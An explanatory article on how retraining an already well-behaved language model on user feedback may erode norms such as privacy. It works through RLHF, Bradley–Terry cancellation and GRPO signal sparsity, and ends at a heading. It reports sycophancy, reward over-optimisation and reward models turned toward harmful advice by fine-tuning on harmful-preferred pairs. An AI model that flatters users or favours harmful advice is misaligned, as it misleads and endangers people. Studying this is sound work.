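# What feedback on an already-aligned model leaves out, and whether retraining on it erodes good behaviour

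## What does feedback on a deployed model record, and what does it leave out?

Companies usually keep training a language model after release, partly on users' reactions to it. This deployment feedback includes ratings, choices between two answers, complaints, and records of behaviour, such as whether someone kept a suggested edit. It is useful for finding out what a model does badly but much less informative about what the model already does well, because people choosing between two acceptable answers have no reason to note what makes both acceptable.

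Suppose an assistant almost never gives away private details about a third person. When someone asks for a colleague's home address, it declines or offers something public instead. Not disclosing such details is a norm, a standard that the model's answers should meet. The violation rate is the share of answers that break the norm, counted only over prompts where the norm applies. For this assistant the rate is 1 in 1,000, so privacy is a satisfied norm, one that the current model almost always follows. Its makers now retrain it on user feedback, hoping for clearer and less stiff answers and not intending to change how it handles privacy. Erosion is an unintended rise in the violation rate caused by this retraining.

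The norm for this imaginary assistant comes from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a written statement of how the company's models should behave. The assistant has to turn down requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when that information is somewhere on the internet. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the phone number and email of Toronto's mayor, and the right answer gives the office's details. When the user says they want the mayor's personal cell number, the right answer declines and offers the office contact again. Refusing to give the office number would also violate the norm, but the 1 in 1,000 figure above counts only disclosures. For some prompts, the Model Spec includes a contrast, which is a pair of answers to the same prompt where one keeps the norm and the other breaks it. Deployment feedback on a satisfied norm hardly ever contains a contrast.

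### The training loop

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

Feedback on a deployed assistant starts with the assistant's own answers. Suppose a user asks for the phone number of a neighbour, Dan, whose dog barks all night. The current model writes two answers. Both decline to give the number, but one is a single stiff line, while the other suggests putting a note through Dan's door and, if that fails, calling the city's noise line. The user or a paid annotator picks the second, more helpful answer.

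Developers use thousands of such choices to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They adjust the model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other.

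Then comes the optimisation. The model in training writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Too much of this ruins the model, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. Developers therefore hold an earlier model fixed, the reference model, and charge the model in training for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The whole objective is:

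$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer from the model in training π, *r* the reward model's score and π_ref the reference model. The larger the number β, the more the penalty counts against reward, and the closer the new model stays to the reference model. The penalty is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. It is largest where the new model puts a lot of probability on answers to which the reference model gave very little. If the reference model is the privacy-keeping assistant from before retraining, disclosures are among those answers, and the penalty discourages them whether or not any user ever commented on one.

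After testing, the developers release the new model, people react to it, and the loop begins again with the new model's answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it. In every cycle, Meta logs conversations, has annotators compare answers, fits new reward models, trains the chat model, and releases it only if it passes automated checks and a round of deliberate attacks by testers. The reference model is a running average of the starting version and later checkpoints, so here the anchor moves. Other loops are much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, a code editor company, can ship a new version of its coding model Composer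 about every five hours, running a suite of tests before each release.

Some developers do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers but adjusts the language model itself. For each answer in a pair, it divides the probability that the new model gives that answer by the probability that the reference model gives it. Training then raises the chosen answer's ratio relative to the rejected answer's. In its basic form DPO needs no fresh answers and no scoring, which makes it cheaper and simpler to run. Lambert points out that it still fits a reward model implicitly, since the logarithm of an answer's ratio, multiplied by β, serves as its score. DPO adds no information to the pairs, so a norm that is missing from them is missing for DPO as well.

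Whichever method they use, developers generally want on-policy data, meaning answers from the same model they are about to train ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts). Lambert notes that, for preference data, the term is used a little loosely and also covers answers from close relatives of the current model. Each model has its own writing patterns, so comparisons of its own answers are more reliable for the kinds of output that training will change. Jackson and colleagues add that data from other models would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

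On-policy data do not always work better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, report that on-policy pairs were about three times as effective as ready-made ones for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. Their explanation is that a model early in its preference training gains most from varied answers, and a model further along gains most from good ones. An assistant that already behaves well is presumably further along, where on-policy data seem to work best. But those data also contain the fewest violations, because the assistant writing the answers has almost stopped committing any.

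### The kinds of feedback

Side-by-side choices are the closest to the textbook feedback loop. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and the public site Arena does the same but also allows a tie. Annotators often rate how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert writes that in several well-known projects, however, the developers trained the reward model only on which answer annotators preferred, not on how strongly they preferred it.

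A thumbs up or thumbs down rates one answer without comparing it to another. Meta trained small models to predict thumbs, "love" reactions, written comments, and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and used only two of them, thumbs up and continuing the conversation, to help rank candidate answers. One of their reasons is that people tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs up comes to favour flattery.

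Users also complain in the conversation itself. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS, for such feedback because asking users directly can be disruptive. Training on this feedback gave mixed results. Asking for a new answer to the same prompt, or closing the tab, is a similar kind of feedback but carries less detail.

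Coding tools yield the most behavioural data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. For Composer, Cursor looks at whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on small models that learn from their users, makes a fair case for such signals, noting that people are much less polite in actions than in words and that some consequences, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, appear only after the conversation ends. It also warns that behaviour is a biased signal, which is why systems that learn from clicks treat a click as a preference for one item over another, not as a judgement of the item itself.

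For the privacy norm, all of these sources share a weakness that has little to do with noise. The feedback comes from the user, but the norm protects someone else. If the assistant had given out Dan's number, the user would have had good reason to click thumbs up, and Dan was not in the conversation to object.

### What a ranking cannot contain

Feedback ranks the answers the model gave, so it carries information about how they differ and next to none about a standard they all meet. In the pair about Dan's dog, the user's choice favours helpfulness over stiffness but does not record that both answers withheld the number. Lambert makes the underlying point that, in preference data generally, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown and need not be right in any absolute sense.

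At a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, with two independently drawn answers to each prompt, about two pairs in every thousand would contain one answer that violates the norm and one that follows it. That figure covers only prompts where the norm applies, and most conversations don't involve a third person's private details. Even in those two pairs, the user might prefer the answer that discloses the details.

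Thumbs up and thumbs down ratings give a model little evidence about a norm that practically every answer keeps, such as discretion. A thumbs up could in principle count in favour of everything in an answer, but the model has to learn which features go with approval and which with disapproval. Since practically all the answers rated thumbs down keep the norm too, it doesn't distinguish them from the answers rated thumbs up.

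Ordinary, sensible engineering can widen the gap. Meta filters its traffic for privacy and safety before annotators see it, so that they receive nothing that identifies a person. This is the right way to treat users' data, but it probably also removes many of the conversations in which a privacy norm applies. Meta bases its questions to annotators on failures its developers have observed, so a fault that has nearly vanished will not get a question. The two permanent questions cover the most frequent faults, needless refusals and repetitive stock phrases. When Meta picks prompts for reinforcement learning, it favours those where the reward model scores the model's answers low or very unevenly. It is therefore unlikely to pick a prompt to which the assistant reliably gives equally good, discreet answers.

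However, Meta does not leave such norms to its users. Nie and colleagues list internal safety data as a separate training ingredient, and describe DPO on a small set of preference pairs as a way to make urgent safety and style fixes. For one norm, that a character should stay true to its description, annotators deliberately look for contrasts between answers that follow it and answers that don't. They find them by mildly provoking the model, tagging the answers that violate the description, and writing a better one if both answers fail.

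### Data, reward model, retrained model

The absence of privacy violations in the feedback doesn't by itself show that retraining will make the model worse at privacy. That conclusion depends on at least two intermediate steps, and each can fail.

One can check whether the feedback data contain the norm without training a model. This involves finding the prompts where the norm applies, then counting how often the responses differ in whether they follow it and how often people chose the one that does.

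A reward model may get the norm right even when the count of contrasts, comparisons where one answer follows the norm and the other breaks it, is near zero. Meta's preference models began as copies of Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model that may well have learned something about privacy in its earlier training. Meta also fits each new reward model to all the batches of comparisons it has collected, so the training data could still include contrasts from an older, worse-behaved version. The way to find out is to give the reward model some contrasts, such as one answer that gives out the personal cell number of Toronto's mayor and another that withholds it, and see which answer scores higher.

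None of this settles what the retrained model does. It could keep protecting Dan's number even though the reward model scores disclosure just as highly, because the KL penalty kept it close to the starting model or because nothing in training pushed the other way. Or optimisation could lead it to kinds of answers that the test pairs did not include, and it could start disclosing the number even though the reward model ranks every test pair correctly. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes a general distinction between judging a fixed set of candidate answers and measuring what a model writes from the prompt alone. If the model would write different answers from the fixed ones, results on the fixed set may not reflect the risk in deployment. Developers can miss such a change before release, as happened with the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which left the model extremely sycophantic.

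So the retrained model has to be tested separately, by sampling its answers on prompts where the norm applies and counting the violations. When the norm is already satisfied, violations are rare, so the test needs many samples. On 1,000 prompts with one answer each, the assistant would be expected to disclose something once before retraining, and twice if its violation rate had doubled. Chance alone often produces a difference that small.

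## Why does a comparison of two compliant answers teach nothing about the norm?

A reward model learns from the difference between two answers' scores, and a norm that both answers keep drops out of that difference.

### How the norm cancels

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

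Here *r* is the reward, and the logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

Suppose people's preferences follow a very simple reward, *r* = *h* + 5*n*, where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *n* is 1 if it keeps the norm and 0 if it breaks it. Breaking the norm then costs as much as losing five points of helpfulness. The developers don't know that the weight is 5, so their reward model has to estimate it, as some number *w*, from people's choices. For the two answers about Dan's barking dog, both of which withhold his phone number, the difference is:

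$$r(A) - r(B) = (h_A + w) - (h_B + w) = h_A - h_B$$

The weight *w* has dropped out of the formula, so the predicted choice is the same whether *w* is 5, 0 or −5. Training finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, but here that probability (the likelihood) is the same for every value of *w*. Even a million such pairs would therefore provide no information about *w*.

When the likelihood is flat in *w*, the estimate of *w* depends on the details of training. Developers often add a small penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. That penalty is then the only thing acting on *w*, and it is smallest at zero, so the estimate is zero and the reward model scores disclosure and discretion equally. Without a penalty, *w* keeps its initial value.

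The cancellation also happens with more than two features. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a paper on choosing which pairs to send to annotators, treats the reward as a weighted sum of many features. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The regression has no constant term, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes none of the predictions. A norm that every answer follows adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't change the predictions either.

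Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but their guarantee counts an error in a weight only to the extent that the compared answers differed on that feature. If the answers never differed on it, the guarantee allows any error in its weight. Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which a model that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best possible model by a fixed amount, however many comparisons the developers collect. A "pessimistic" estimate, which marks down kinds of answers that are rare in the data, does much better under certain assumptions about coverage. For the privacy assistant, this estimate would mark down disclosures simply because the data contain few of them.

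### What twenty contrasts can show

A model that satisfies a norm may still violate it occasionally. If it does so in 1 of every 1,000 answers to prompts where the norm applies, about two in every thousand pairs will contain one compliant answer and one violation, so 10,000 comparisons should include about 20 such pairs.

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a parameter, and one divided by its square root is roughly the standard error of the estimate. In the formula that Shen and colleagues use, a comparison contributes the squared difference in the feature multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the choice. The 9,980 pairs without a contrast contribute nothing about *w*, because the difference is zero. A contrast between two equally helpful answers contributes:

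$$\sigma(5)\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.9933 \times 0.0067 \approx 0.0066$$

Twenty of them add up to about 0.13, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 on a weight whose true value is 5.

The standard error is only a rough guide with so few contrasts, and it understates how much they reveal about the direction of the preference. If the true weight is 5, there is an 87% chance that people choose the norm-keeping answer all 20 times. If the weight were zero, this would happen about once in a million tries, so the developers can be confident that people prefer the norm kept. But a weight of 3 would produce the same result 38% of the time, and a weight of 10 almost always. The likelihood keeps rising as *w* grows, without reaching a peak, so in practice the estimate depends on the penalty or on when training stops.

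The reward model has to estimate the size of the norm's weight correctly, as well as its sign, because it adds the norm's contribution to the rest of the score. Suppose disclosing Dan's number makes an answer three points more helpful to the user. With the true weight of 5, the answer that discloses it scores two points lower than one that doesn't, but with an estimated weight of 2 it scores one point higher.

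Shen and colleagues liken a lopsided comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. An even match would score 0.25 on the scale above, nearly 40 times as much as one of these contrasts. The best contrasts for measuring the weight are therefore those where the disclosing answer is about five points more helpful and people are torn between the two answers. Twenty of those would cut the standard error to about 0.45, provided the helpfulness scores were already accurate, but ordinary sampling does not tend to produce them.

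Some carelessness among annotators would help identify the weight. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) study people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, and prove that the usual model can fail to identify the reward when the choices contain no noise. In the privacy example, a person who always picks the higher-reward answer chooses the same way between two equally helpful answers whether the weight is 1 or 5. The size of the gap shows only if people sometimes choose the lower-reward answer.

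*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) represents attention as a number that multiplies the reward difference before the annotator chooses. At half attention, the difference of 5 would act like 2.5, and the standard error from 20 contrasts would fall from 2.7 to about 1.7. That gain depends on knowing how attentive the annotators were. If both attention and the reward difference are unknown, one comparison isn't enough to distinguish them, and a strong norm judged carelessly looks the same as a weaker norm judged carefully. For comparisons that are already close to even, inattention only does harm, because the maximum information in a label falls with the square of attention.

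### Groups of answers in reinforcement learning

The norm's contribution to the reward can cancel again when developers optimise the language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each a reward. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

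Suppose the rewards come from a reward model that has somehow learned the correct weight of 5. If every answer in the group follows the norm, each reward includes the same 5, and so does the average, so subtracting the average removes it. The group still pushes the model towards helpfulness, but not towards following the norm.

Developers can also reward the norm directly, with an automatic checker that gives 1 to an answer that keeps it and 0 to one that breaks it. When all the answers pass, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient at all. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact size of the update for rewards of this kind. If *k* of the *G* answers in a group pass, the update is:

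$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{d}_{\text{pass}} - \bar{d}_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

Each *d* is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make one answer more likely, and the bars denote averages over the passing and failing answers. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group, which Bay and Yearick call silent. If each answer passes with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers is silent with probability *p*<sup>G</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>. With groups of 8 and a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, 99.2% of groups are silent and give no signal about the norm. For half the groups to give a signal, each would need nearly 700 answers.

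GRPO responds strongly when a group contains a violation. One failure among eight answers gives a multiplier of 0.33, out of a maximum of 0.5. The response is weak overall only because violations are so rare. Averaged over all groups, the multiplier is about 0.0026, compared with about 0.47 for a prompt on which the model passes half the time.

Two popular variants treat these groups differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which cuts the multiplier for a single failure from 0.33 to 0.11. DAPO throws away silent groups and samples replacements, so at this violation rate it would sample about 125 groups, or 1,000 answers, for each group it kept. Silent groups are common in ordinary training too. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of 8 would be silent.

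A group of answers that all get the same reward can still change the model, because the KL penalty still applies if the developers use one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this effect with 190 mathematics problems on which a small Qwen model got either all of 512 attempts right or all of them wrong. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. This is fairly reassuring for a norm the model already follows, because the penalty pulls the model back towards a reference model that also follows it.

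The share of groups that give no signal also changes as the model does. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the evolving model determines which prompts still give a signal. If the violation rate rose to 1%, nearly 8% of groups of 8 would contain a violation, and at 10% more than half would. A checker would therefore start to correct erosion only after some had occurred. At a 1% violation rate, about 200 in every 10,000 user comparisons would also pair a compliant answer with a violation, but these would push the model back towards the norm only if users preferred the compliant answer.

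### Features that occur together

So far *n* has been a separate feature with its own weight. A neural network has no separate weight for privacy, and answers that keep a norm tend to share other features. Training on those features can change how the reward model ranks a disclosure.

Suppose users rate an answer one point lower for each stiff phrase of the kind that often comes with a refusal, such as "I'm unable to share that." The reward model can learn this correctly from pairs where both answers keep the norm, because some discreet answers contain more of these phrases than others. Now suppose it compares a discreet answer containing two stiff phrases with a disclosing answer that has none and is otherwise equally good. If it gives the norm no weight, it scores the disclosing answer two points higher, although users would actually rate that answer three points lower. The reward model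 is right about the phrasing, but it hasn't learned the penalty for disclosure that should outweigh it.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use causal inference to analyse this kind of problem. One of their conditions for predicting preferences about new answers is latent positivity, which requires every combination of the features people care about to have some chance of appearing in the data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When a model already follows a norm, the data come close to violating this condition, because combinations that include a broken norm almost never appear.

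Researchers tested the effect of correlated features on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled pairs using a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two features in the training data. They then evaluated the reward models on unseen pairs with the same correlation as in training and on pairs with a negative correlation. Accuracy on the two sets was 69.3% and 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated in training, and 67.6% and 57.8% at a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the real dataset's 0.63, it was 67.8% and 59.7%.

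A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the same source would have seen accuracy fall by less than two points and might not have worried. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the difficulty is statistical. The rare combinations were still present, so unlimited data would in principle have separated the two features. The 20 contrasts in 10,000 could likewise separate the norm from the phrasing that goes with it, but there are very few of them.

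### The score depends on which answers the model gave

Even unlimited data would not resolve this if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a single score and that how often people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that when this assumption fails, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the model produced. This is because the fitted scores match each answer's average win rate against the sampled answers.

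Suppose there are three possible answers about Dan: a helpful and discreet one, a stiff refusal, and a disclosure. People prefer the helpful answer to the refusal 80% of the time and to the disclosure 90% of the time, but they prefer the disclosure to the refusal 60% of the time. No set of three scores can reproduce all of these percentages. If nearly all the sampled answers are stiff refusals, the disclosure's score depends almost entirely on how it compares with refusals, and it scores 0.4 points above them. If nearly all the sampled answers are helpful and discreet, the disclosure and the refusal both get their scores from comparisons with that answer, and the disclosure scores 0.8 points below the refusal. The order changes because a different assistant supplied the answers, while people's preferences stay the same.

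The theorem assumes infinite data, and win rates match only for answers the model has some chance of giving. With real data, the disclosure's score would also be very noisy, because it would depend on only a few comparisons. Developers who pool comparisons from several versions of a model, as Meta does, fit the reward to a mixture of those versions' answers.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. Ideally, its predictions don't depend on how the developers sampled the answers, so it can be reused from one round of training to the next. But Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, its accuracy depends on how many comparisons of each kind it was trained on. A preference model trained on compliant pairs would also have almost no disclosures to learn from.

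### What pretraining supplies

The main objection to the argument so far is that a reward model starts out as a language model, whose earlier training may already lead it to rank a disclosure below a polite refusal. The mathematics partly supports this objection. A flat likelihood pushes the weight on the norm neither up nor down, so if pretraining has set the weight at 5, it should stay there unless a penalty or a related feature moves it.

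Reward models inherit some biases from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any reward training.

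Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and did not close. In separate runs, evening out the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

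So a leaning from pretraining can survive a lot of preference data, which is encouraging for a norm the data don't cover. But Christian and colleagues measured broad values through one-word answers, which is quite different from asking whether an assistant should give out a neighbour's phone number. The preference pairs may also have contained some evidence about these values, so the partial narrowing doesn't show what happens to a value when the data contain no evidence about it. And the developers of these reward models did not choose the leanings their models inherited.

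Older evidence is much less favourable to the objection. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, describes preference models trained on 42,000 comparisons, in mixes ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. It reports that models trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer. If pretraining had given them a dependable preference for harmless answers, they should have beaten chance.

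However, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict unusually often. The harmlessness prompts were designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the safest answer is often a plain refusal, which a model trained on helpfulness learns to score low. This is the same problem as with the stiff phrases, on a larger scale. In the same paper, adding comparisons of summaries to the mix did not worsen results on either objective. A norm that rarely conflicts with helpfulness should therefore fare better than harmlessness did, but privacy conflicts with helpfulness whenever a user wants someone else's details.

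Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version of the same data, with artificial labels for how someone judging harmlessness would have rated the helpfulness pairs, and how someone judging helpfulness would have rated the harmlessness pairs. They told their reward models which objective each label reflected. When each objective appeared in training only with its own kind of prompt, all three model designs scored just under 55% on prompts paired with the other objective, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as they mixed both kinds of prompt into the training data for each objective. These models had at least trained on both objectives, which may be why they did not fall below chance.

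More recent work comes closer to the situation of a developer retraining a good reward model. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples in one narrow area produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas. They took two strong public reward models, already trained on 26 million preference pairs, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, always marking the harmful answer as preferred. In one medical pair, a parent describes a toddler's first seizure with a fever, and the "preferred" answer says there is usually no need to go to the emergency department.

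The models were then tested on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher. After fine-tuning on medical pairs, it did so 86% of the time in the other seven areas, and after fine-tuning on financial pairs, it did so 97% of the time. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, fell by only about five points.

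These harmful pairs are very different from ordinary feedback on a well-behaved assistant, because every pair was a contrast and every label favoured the wrong answer. At a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting 1,000 contrasts would take about half a million relevant comparisons, and users would have to prefer the violation in every one of those contrasts. The result shows that a small amount of consistently bad data can overturn what a reward model has learned from pretraining and millions of comparisons, but not that missing data can do so.

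In the more relevant control experiment, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was always preferred. These pairs compare two compliant answers, and nothing in their labels favours harm. Afterwards the model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from zero, and in 22% of the medical test pairs. Its average margin in favour of the sound answer fell from about 37 points to about 3.

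Part of that fall is only a change of scale, because fine-tuning generally moved the model's scores closer together. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not change any ranking. But the average margin also fell relative to its variation across pairs, from about 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3, which is enough to explain roughly one ranking in ten reversing.

Correlated features may also explain some of this. When Puri and Prakash inspected the control pairs, they found that the politer answers also tended to be vaguer, and that the harmful answers in their tests tended to be more reassuring. Training a model to prefer warm, unspecific advice might therefore have made it somewhat more likely to prefer harmful advice. On a separate set of broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the control model almost never preferred the harmful answer.

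Ordinary feedback also differs from this control because developers rarely fine-tune a finished reward model on a single topic and a single preference. Mixing in older comparisons might well preserve the margin. Puri and Prakash tested two models from one developer, mostly with one training run per condition. Still, the control shows fairly directly that training on two acceptable answers can weaken a reward model's preference for an acceptable answer over a harmful one. Checking only which answer scores higher would miss most of this change, so developers should also record the size of the margin relative to the spread of the scores.

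A weaker reward model doesn't necessarily produce a worse assistant. When Puri and Prakash used DPO to train the underlying Llama language model on the same harmful pairs, its preference for harmful answers on the test pairs, measured by the probability it assigned them, rose from 25% to around 70%. Yet none of the 800 answers it wrote to the broad questions was misaligned. They did not train a language model against any of their altered reward models, so the effect of a smaller margin on an assistant's answers remains untested.

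## What do real feedback datasets contain, and what do they miss?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a dataset's measurable preferences and its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences concern features that vary between the two answers in a pair, while expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer people choose. For example, if the two answers to every prompt were both secular or both traditional in outlook, a preference for one outlook over the other would not be measurable.

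### Values that models rarely express

Real datasets come close to that example. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the values people want in a chatbot's answers with the values models express. It used two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (such as religion and deference to authority) to secular-rational values (such as reason and individual choice). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy and diversity).

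The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, two from opposite ends of one of two value scales and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In all five countries, people's choices spread widely over both scales.

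Then 21 models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell. In English, nearly all the models' scores lay on the secular-rational and self-expression side, compared with only 41% of people's scores. People's scores here leave out the times they chose the default Llama answer. They did so in 61% of cases in the United States and 35% in India, so evidently many people were content with what a model normally writes. Including those choices shifts people's scores towards self-expression, but they remain balanced between traditional and secular-rational preferences.

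Annotators usually compare at most four answers, so Zhang and colleagues checked what a set of four contains. They report that 60 to 80% of sets had no traditional or survival answer. Averaged across models, traditional values appeared in only 15% of sets, slightly less than that range implies, and survival values appeared in 30%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each next word more random, varied the wording but did not reliably vary the values.

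Ordinary sampling draws each answer independently, so if a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four has about a 15% chance of containing one. Under negatively correlated sampling, each answer makes others of the same kind less likely in that set. Zhang and colleagues do this with one prompt that asks the model for four responses "that represent diverse values". The model writes all four in a single output, so it can make each differ from the earlier ones. Although the prompt doesn't mention the two scales, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. The models could already write such answers but seldom did under ordinary sampling.

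The next experiment tested whether this matters for training. It used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, with 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing. Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the dataset:

- four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B
- PRISM's original answers, drawn independently from 21 models
- four negatively correlated answers from Llama 3.3 70B

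For each of the four values in turn, GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best expressed it. The researchers then tried to teach that value to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. They put ten chosen answers in the prompt as examples, fine-tuned on the chosen answers, or followed that fine-tuning with either DPO or GRPO. Finally, GPT-4o compared each new model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the new model expresses the value no more than the old one did. For the larger model after DPO, the win rates were:

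| Value taught | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

The other methods gave similar results. Across the three kinds of fine-tuning, 38 of the 48 win rates with independent answers were below 60%, while negatively correlated answers usually gave 70 to 90%, except on secular-rational values, where they gave 55 to 70%. Putting examples in the prompt worked unevenly, with win rates from 43 to 86% even with negatively correlated answers. Still, negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model, and one model sampled this way did much better than 21 models sampled independently.

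The labelling rule helps explain the failures. When the four answers expressed a value equally, the label was an arbitrary choice among them. Training on it teaches the model nothing about the value, for the same reason that the norm's weight cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula.

The study concerns values on which people differ, and is meant to help models serve people on both sides. A privacy norm is different because the developers want the assistant to follow it with everyone. So the experiment shows that missing contrasts prevent learning, but it doesn't test a norm the model already follows. Its training labels also came from GPT-4o rather than people, and agreed with hand labels about 86% of the time on one scale and 78% on the other.

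The secular-rational row comes closest to showing a norm that models already satisfy, since they lean that way by default. Training on independent answers could hardly strengthen this value, but the win rate of about 50% means that it didn't weaken it either. However, when the larger model was trained with GRPO towards self-expression on independent answers from a single model, its win rate was 43%, so it expressed that value somewhat less than before.

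The gap would be much wider for a norm the model already follows than for these values. If the model disclosed a neighbour's phone number in 1 of every 1,000 answers, only about 0.4% of four-answer sets would include a disclosure, compared with 15% that include a traditional answer. Asking for diverse values might not produce a disclosure either, since withholding the number is compatible with most values.

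### What the sampling method makes measurable

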